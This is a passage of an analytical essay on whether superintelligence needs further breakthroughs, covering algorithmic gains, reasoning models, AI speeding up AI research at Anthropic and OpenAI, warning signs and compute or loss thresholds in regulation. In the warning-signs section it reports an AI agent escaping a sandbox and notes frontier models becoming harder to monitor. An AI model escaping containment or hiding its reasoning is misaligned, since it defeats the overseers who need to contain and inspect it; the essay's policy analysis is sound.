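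The line between large and small ideas isn't fixed, and an idea that one survey lists as a refinement could be counted as a breakthrough in the next. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a small change that gives a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought cites one later study that found a sevenfold gain for training runs of 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain for runs a hundred times smaller. Although their estimates differ, both studies found that the gain grows with computing power.

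### Reasoning models as a test case

Both papers cover only the period before reasoning models. These models are a useful test because they came from one recognisable idea and appeared when several groups were measuring AI's abilities.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the earliest reasoning models did as well on hard science and mathematics questions as ordinary models with about ten times as much training compute. On those tests, the gain from reasoning was about as large as the gain Ho and colleagues estimate for the transformer. It was equal to about one year of ordinary progress if effective compute grows tenfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume. However, a model that thinks for longer costs more to run.

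Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index, on which the best models' scores rose like this:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

Models without reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year. The step from o1-mini to o1 was a jump, gaining as much in three months. But between September 2024 and November 2025 the top score rose by about 17 points, compared with 7 at the old rate. The extra ten points came over fourteen months and from at least two companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that, on three of its four measures, the best fit was a single jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as the one for models without reasoning.

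It is hard to say when the change began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024 on its own index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an essay on LessWrong, puts it in February or March 2024, months before the public could use any reasoning model, and notes that several non-reasoning models already fit the faster trend. Either the change can't be dated to within half a year from these statistics, or something besides reasoning models was also speeding up progress. People who watched only these measures would have struggled to recognise the most important new idea of those years when it arrived.

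Rivals caught up quickly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks*, o1 led the index for just over three months, compared with about a year for GPT-4. This fits Hanson's expectation that competitors soon copy good ideas.

Reasoning may also have needed a certain scale to work at all. In reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model that makes 16 attempts at each problem will get a reward on about one problem in 600 if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and on about four problems in five if it succeeds once in ten. Ho thinks such training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, and Forethought suspects that the value of the training still grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured this kind of growth for the transformer, but nobody has done so for reasoning.

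### Found abruptly, felt gradually

The transformer and reasoning models suggest that an idea can appear suddenly and still take years to have most of its effect. When researchers introduced the transformer, nobody had the computers that later made it worth 352. Its advantage grew as companies bought those computers, and the public saw a series of better models instead of one leap. If the last idea needed for superintelligence is like this, people would have some time between its discovery and its full effect, depending largely on how fast developers could add computing power.

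A careful developer could also predict the effect of such an idea from small experiments. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight processors of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017, which was enough to show that the transformer's curve was steeper. A company that compares methods at several model sizes can roughly estimate how much a new one will help in a model thousands of times larger. Outsiders could make the same estimate only if the company published its results.

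But testing an important idea at only one small size can make it look unimportant. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a 2019 change to the transformer that saves memory. Researchers first tried it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It later became an important part of several large models. Some ideas may make small models worse, and researchers could abandon them without learning how they would affect large ones.

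The gradual pattern also depends on finding the idea early, while computers are still growing into it. If nobody had tried a transformer until 2023, computers big enough for a large training run would already have existed, and the first such run could have delivered the whole 352-fold gain at once. In the worked case above, each year of delay makes the eventual jump 71% larger, so an idea that gives a tenfold gain today would give an almost 150-fold gain if somebody found it five years later.

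Forethought gives a reason to think long delays are unlikely. As computing power grows, an overlooked idea becomes easier to notice, because even a clumsy version will beat a well-tuned older method. This argument works for ideas close to what researchers already try, but it is weaker for an approach that hardly anyone is testing at scale, like the one Byrnes expects.

Byrnes thinks people found most of the available efficiency in transformers soon after taking them up. If the same happens with a new paradigm, it could get close to its best performance quickly, leaving little time between a promising version and an overwhelming one. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and the argument leaves out how much language models owed to better data and larger computers, both of which took years to build up. He expects his new paradigm to need far less of either. If he is wrong, its first version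 would probably need a long period of improvement, as the first transformers did.

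## Whether AI systems can find the missing breakthroughs themselves

People have found almost all the ideas behind today's AI, and the earlier estimates of waiting times assume that they will keep searching at about the same speed. If AI does the searching, several breakthroughs could arrive within months, so the number still missing may matter less than how fast AI can search.

In the earlier example, researchers took nine years on average to find three breakthroughs in sequence. If research went ten times faster, the average would fall to about eleven months. The average wait between the second breakthrough and the last would shrink from three years to less than four months, and in one case out of twenty the wait would be less than six days. Anyone who planned to treat the second breakthrough as a warning would have much less time to respond.

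Some parts of research won't go ten times faster, though. A training run that takes three months still takes three months, however quickly somebody designed it. If a share f of the work stays as slow as before and the rest goes s times faster, the overall gain is

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s).

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much faster a project can go when only part of the work is sped up. If 30% of the work still takes as long as before, the whole project can go at most about 3.3 times faster, even if the rest takes no time.

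| Share of the work that stays slow | Average wait if the rest goes 10 times faster | Average wait if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | None |
| 10% | 1.7 years | 11 months |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 4.5 years |

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied the company's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points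 out that the team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising either.

The published part of the evidence is a trend in Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR found that the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

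METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part at the start. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates would have been the most direct evidence of whether AI was helping to find new ideas or only helping people carry out old ones.

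One researcher said in the interviews that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

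### Why researchers must speed up more than progress does

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.
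2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, and only labour increases, it must rise by the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. To keep up the new pace, they need still more help from AI, so the required gain in labour is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calls the last figure very uncertain. It is close to the result of informal polls at Anthropic, where employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because employees had voted with emoji reactions.

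In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computers for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, which is a different budget. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

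If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half.

By the same equation, if a company had ten times as much labour but the same computers, its search for breakthroughs would go 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times faster. The nine-year wait would shrink to about two and a half years. Cutting it to eleven months would also require ten times as much computing power for experiments. However, the equation describes the ordinary flow of improvements, and nobody has shown that it also applies to rare large ideas.

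### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure about themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed a way to track how much of AI research is done by AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

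By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work without human involvement. However, a Claude model did the grading, and the share of tasks AI leads may not match its share of progress. If people still lead the few tasks on which new ideas depend, the index could reach 90% without AI having found a breakthrough.

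Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that researchers' output more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

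Employees' own estimates are higher. In March, the median estimate among 130 responses from Anthropic's research staff was a productivity gain of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helped the company as much as if its staff did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

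OpenAI's figures measure effort better than discovery. Its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, but that is running time and doesn't mean research went three times faster (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Agents also needed human help in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

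The agents have improved quickly since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the 46% success rate given earlier for two-to-four-hour tasks was up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

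### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic's most impressive results come from work where someone had already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

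In another project, agents had to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's results and those of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which shared their findings, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

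Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another model, which was given the outcome of each session, judged whether the AI or the person had made the better choice. The AI won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that AI's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that AI has better judgement than people, because the test used only cases in which the person had gone wrong.

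Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody knows whether present training methods can teach AI to choose important problems. It considers it possible but unlikely that scaling can't produce the judgement of a great researcher and that getting past this limit would take a new idea. In that case, AI would lack the judgement it needed to find that idea.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though it is close to the minimum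 most definitions require.

AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one of OpenAI's systems took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Patel argues that AI does especially well where success comes from enormous persistence and from connecting ideas across many neighbouring fields.

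He thinks AI research rewards these strengths even more than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand something, so they value a new concept much more than a list of settled conjectures. AI companies will use a recipe that trains better models even if no one understands why it works. Working through thousands of minor ideas might therefore be an excellent way to improve AI, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

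His example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, has an unfinished essay on how somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had seen that attention could pass information across long stretches of text and let computers do more of the training in parallel. If the pieces were all available, an AI that tried many combinations might have found the right one.

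Douglas's claim is plausible partly because the transformer helps even small models. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its gain was nearly eightfold, large enough to stand out clearly to a machine testing combinations of ideas. But the right pieces are much easier to pick out in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 had many other promising ideas to combine, and most of those combinations would have failed. Douglas's account shows that the transformer was within reach, but not how many failed combinations a search would have tried first.

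### Proving and asking

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the same results. In an essay that Patel quotes, he accepts that AI systems are starting to automate proof, but says "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find deep new fields of mathematics. In a Millennium Prize problem, people have already worked out what is worth asking and stated it exactly.

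Patel replies that AI solved such a problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so it may not need that ability to transform AI research either. His reply is strong for problems people have already posed. Researchers have described continual learning, better memory and long-range planning as gaps for years, and an AI could work on any of them without having to identify the gap first. Ord's objection still stands if AI lacks something that nobody has identified.

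Patel's comparison has another weakness. A proof that passes a computer's check is correct, but a result in AI research may hold for a small model and disappear in a large one, as happened with the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models. An AI searching for ideas can therefore collect many apparent successes that are worth little, and somebody has to pay for large training runs to identify them.

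### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI finds many improvements, it doesn't follow that they will come faster and faster. Suppose each improvement speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement r times as large, which brings another r² times as large, and so on. If r is less than 1, the whole series adds up to

1 ÷ (1 − r)

times the first improvement, so the loop only amplifies progress that has some other source, such as more chips or staff. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself. Above 1, growth becomes hyperbolic, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues trace to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. They add that in real systems something always slows such growth before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

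In September 2026, Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put r between 0.1 and 0.2. The feedback would then add 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway. One of Naam's reasons is that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. On those figures, each tenfold increase in token use came with only about 25% more experiments.

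METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks later, gives a rough way to check Naam's estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. Setting 1 ÷ (1 − r) equal to 1.67 gives an r of 0.4. The table repeats this calculation for other readings of the evidence, using 45% as an example of an AI share below half.

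| Pace compared with before | Share of the increase due to AI | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 45% | 0.13 |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 0.23 |
| 2 times | 45% | 0.23 |
| 2 times | 80% | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 80% | 0.53 |

The most cautious reading matches Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, while METR's central estimates make it two to four times as strong. None of the readings reaches 1. But the conversion assumes that the new pace has settled, and a year may be too short for that. It also assumes that r stays the same, but r has probably been rising, since AI led almost none of Anthropic's research in February and a quarter of it by August. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

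Naam could answer that METR's main measurement comes from tasks with clear answers, where he expects benchmarks to exaggerate. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

### A million copies of the same researcher

Companies can run very large numbers of AI researchers at once, so it matters whether many working together can find breakthroughs that one can't. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) looks at experiments with groups of agents and concludes that adding agents mostly increases speed. Larger groups finish a collection of problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink rapidly as the group grows and may stop altogether.

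If one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, then a thousand agents working independently have a 63% chance of solving it at least once, and ten thousand are almost certain to. But copies of one model have learned the same things and may well share the same blind spots. If none of them can think of the necessary idea, running more copies won't help.

Naam suspects that the loop needs conceptual breakthroughs to become self-sustaining and doubts that crowds of agents can make them. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, agents that shared their findings far outperformed two people on an open research problem, which is some evidence against his view. The result is not conclusive, because the agents had a score to aim at and their method worked less well outside the test.

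Anthropic answers the general worry by arguing that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress in between is routine work, which AI now does well. This is a good reason to expect rapid improvement even if AI never has a deep idea. But in making this argument, Anthropic also grants Naam's point about breakthroughs. If superintelligence needs several of them, faster routine work may only mean that researchers start waiting for the next one sooner.

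### How long a test takes

However clever a researcher is, an experiment takes time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a mathematical limit. In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability b, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a useful one with probability p. Its chance of testing something useful is

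b + (1 − b) × p.

Every test takes equally long, whoever chose it. The table compares an agent whose b is 0.9 with one whose b is 0.1.

| Share of hypotheses that are useful | Cleverer agent's chance | Other agent's chance | How much faster the cleverer agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 11% | 8.3 times |

The advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but it cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times. Luuk also simulated whole research programmes. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took as long as a physical experiment, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

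The ceiling follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the model, a cleverer agent chooses better tests, but it can't invent a quicker test or replace ten experiments with one that settles the same question, both of which good scientists do. The ceiling also depends on the starting point, and would be 900 instead of nine if the weaker agent's b were 0.001.

Luuk's more basic point is that no amount of intelligence removes the time a necessary test takes. This is sound, but it applies much more to medicine or manufacturing than to AI, and Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work. AI research is digital, but some of its tests are still slow. Testing an idea that helps small models takes hours or days of computing. Testing one that helps only large models may take a training run of several months, on computers that the company also wants for other things.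 A team that can do only one of these runs at a time can try about four such ideas a year.

### Which breakthroughs AI can find now

The evidence varies with how precisely somebody can state the goal and how soon a test gives an answer.

| Kind of advance | Example | Evidence that AI can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A faster way to do something known | Training code that runs 52 times faster | Strong |
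| The answer to an exact question | The Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow | Strong in mathematics |
| A combination of known parts that helps small models | The transformer, on Douglas's account | Plausible, but not yet shown |
| An idea that helps only large models | Multi-query attention | Little, and tests are slow |
| A method that starts out worse than existing ones | Byrnes's brain-like AGI | None |
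| A new question or field | General relativity | Very little |

Continual learning probably falls in the third or fourth row. Researchers can already measure whether a network forgets old tasks or loses its ability to learn new ones, which gives AI systems scores to improve. It looks like one of the gaps on Hassabis's list that AI is most likely to help close soon. Planning over several years is a much worse target, because nobody can tell quickly whether a ten-year plan was good.

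Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the new paradigm he expects. He thinks the method will do less than language models until shortly before it overtakes them, so an automated search that keeps only what raises the score would discard it early. For AI to find such a method, somebody would have to tell it to ignore the score for a while, or it would have to decide that a poor result was worth pursuing. Researchers with good judgement sometimes pursue poor results, but this is the kind of choice for which there is the least evidence about AI.

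Anthropic and OpenAI may know more than they have published. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders learned this in November. At ten times today's research speed, a delay that long would equal the average wait between breakthroughs.

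## What signs would appear and what can be prepared in advance

Staff at a laboratory may know about a danger for months before anyone outside does, so a sign that gives them early warning can reach everyone else too late. The length of that delay depends on what is still needed for superintelligence. The last column of this table relies on the growth rates and waiting times from earlier sections and is no more certain than they are.

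| What is missing | What an outsider sees | What a government sees | What a laboratory sees | Order and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | Released models that finish longer and longer tasks | New data centres, chip orders and demand for electricity | Better scores in unreleased models | Government first, often years ahead; then the laboratory; outsiders some months later |
| One breakthrough | Perhaps a paper that few people read | Probably nothing unusual | A small system that does something language models can't | The laboratory alone, at most two years ahead and possibly not at all |
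| Several breakthroughs | Papers and products that close one gap at a time | The same, plus reports from companies it regulates | A working prototype of each missing ability | Everyone sees the early gaps close, years ahead; perhaps only the laboratory sees the last, weeks ahead |
| Many small improvements | Failures in widely used products | A growing number of incident reports | Milder versions of the same failures | Laboratory first, others soon after; from a few months to two years ahead at today's pace |

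Governments can see scaling coming because large data centres take a long time to build. Tyre argued that they lose this advantage if superintelligence still requires one decisive idea. Byrnes thinks the most important research is done by people who try out ideas on toy models and publish the results openly. The evidence would be public, but it would look like thousands of other papers. Once the method is well known, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, so governments would have no short list of companies to watch.

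Outsiders can test for some of the missing abilities without access to an AI lab. To look for continual learning, for example, they could give an AI product the same unfamiliar kind of job every month and see whether it gets better without a new release. If it does, one gap would have closed, but they still wouldn't know how many were left.

If progress comes in small steps, the main sign is trouble that gradually gets worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be sealed off from all others. Christiano's view predicts early trouble like this, but many people who expect scaling to be enough would also predict it, so the escape is weak evidence about how many breakthroughs are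 missing.

### Signs that stay inside a laboratory

The recent speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining began around February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 per year before then and by about 0.156 per year afterwards. Outsiders learned of this on 22 November, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would have grown more than fivefold in the intervening nine months.

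Pachocki wrote that his company had thought carefully before publishing, because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic had a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own charts, published on 4 December, included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

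If a company uses such a model only for its own research, customers won't discover what it can do. The laboratory may miss signs too, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). No one can test for an ability they haven't thought of. Pachocki expects further large gains in ability as prediction improves, but doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today.

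Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require something similar. These measures could let outsiders learn of decisive work at a large company with much less delay, but they wouldn't help if the work happens in a group that nobody has thought to inspect.

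### Why a sign may not work as an alarm

People may not act on a sign even when it is public. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. 75% of students reacted when they were alone, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, even when they believe there is a fire.

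A fire alarm solves this problem. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too, and that nobody will laugh at people who leave. In his view, a sign works as an alarm only if people accept it and know that others accept it. He argued that AGI would have no such sign, and that major inventions have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists working on them. A reader on the forum MetaFilter objected that AI has the opposite record, because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both observations can be true, and together they are a good reason not to use experts' expectations as the alarm.

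*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a page that explains Yudkowsky's argument, would call an AI's attempt to break out of a laboratory a "warning shot". A fire alarm would be an event that people had widely agreed to treat as a sign that AGI was close. The page's example is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People have also proposed chess, Go, art and driving, but no proposal won general agreement, and AI passed each one without setting off an alarm. The same happened when AI won gold at the Olympiad in 2025.

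The events of 2026 are a harder test, because the warnings now come from the AI companies themselves. In September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked the United Nations Security Council for shared standards for the most advanced AI. Constantin also mentions a July call from 1,134 staff at AI companies. The companies have agreed to develop safety standards under an accord with the White House. People can now say publicly, without looking foolish, that they fear losing control of AI, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky thought an alarm was for.

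People still disagree about what to do. OpenAI paused after the escape, but by November it had an unreleased model that predicted text better than any it had released. Some forecasters called for an urgent slowdown that month, while Naam argued that their charts were wrong. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim calls for a halt to all training until there are agreed rules. So far the evidence mostly supports Yudkowsky, since people talk openly about the warning signs but no event has led them to act together.

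His argument also suggests a remedy, since people install fire alarms before there is a fire. Governments and companies could agree in advance on a measurement and on what they will do when it reaches a certain level. Several such agreements already exist or are under discussion, and each depends on an assumption about what is still missing for superintelligence.

### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

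California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Its strictest duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

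These thresholds make sense if danger comes from scaling, because only a few companies can afford such expensive training runs, and the rules don't burden small ones. They fit Byrnes's scenario badly, since he estimates that training a human-level system would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, 1/5,000 of the threshold, and a small research group might have no revenue. The deadlines are also suited to a fairly slow takeoff. If an AI could take control within hours or days, as Tyre fears, a report within 72 hours might be too late.

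The compute threshold is already a poor fit for language models. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including models that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 training operations, some of them considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because of the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25.

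Cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, would cover many more models, but better algorithms would gradually undo the effect. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about two years. At six times a year, that would take about fifteen months. The lower threshold would also still be 500 times too high to cover the system Byrnes imagines.

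Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China mostly assume that more capable AI will come from larger pretraining runs. Companies were already turning to models that reason at length when people use them, and a limit on training compute doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning.

International agreements face the same difficulty. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal for countries to publish their advances in algorithms and monitor every group of computers large enough to use them. The plan fails if unmonitored computers are enough to use those advances. One reader replied that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more computing power. Another thought the news would still make secret projects easier than the plan assumed, so a pause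 could not last as long.

Rules could instead depend on what a model can do, as McCandlish also suggests. They would cover a model built with a cheap new method as well as one built with an expensive old method, if somebody tests the model in time.

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

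They suggest measuring perplexity, which comes from the prediction error that Pachocki published. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester calculates −ln p for each token in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The average over a long text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower value means better prediction. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, while a loss of 0.69 means about 50%.

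Pachocki expects new abilities that could transform society when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to promise not to pass a common limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's o3 has a loss of about 0.902. The loss would take about nine years to fall from there to 0.7 at the rate of 2022 to 2025, but about fifteen months at the rate since early 2026.

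A measure based on a model's loss would detect some breakthroughs that a compute threshold misses, including any that mainly affect pretraining. If a new method lets a model learn much more from the same training run, its loss will fall even though the amount of computing stays the same.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by changing how they train or how they run the test. And if they could not lower the loss any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

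Kaplan's published figures include these OpenAI models, according to oaoage's summary in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives each model's score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the difference equals more than two and a half years of progress at that rate, if the two versions of the index are comparable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores well below o3. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before either of the reasoning models.

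So one important new idea already did not show up in this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. A system like the one Byrnes expects might have no comparable loss, because it wouldn't learn by predicting text. Pachocki does say the limit should also rest on "other measurements", and for a new paradigm it would have to rest almost entirely on them.

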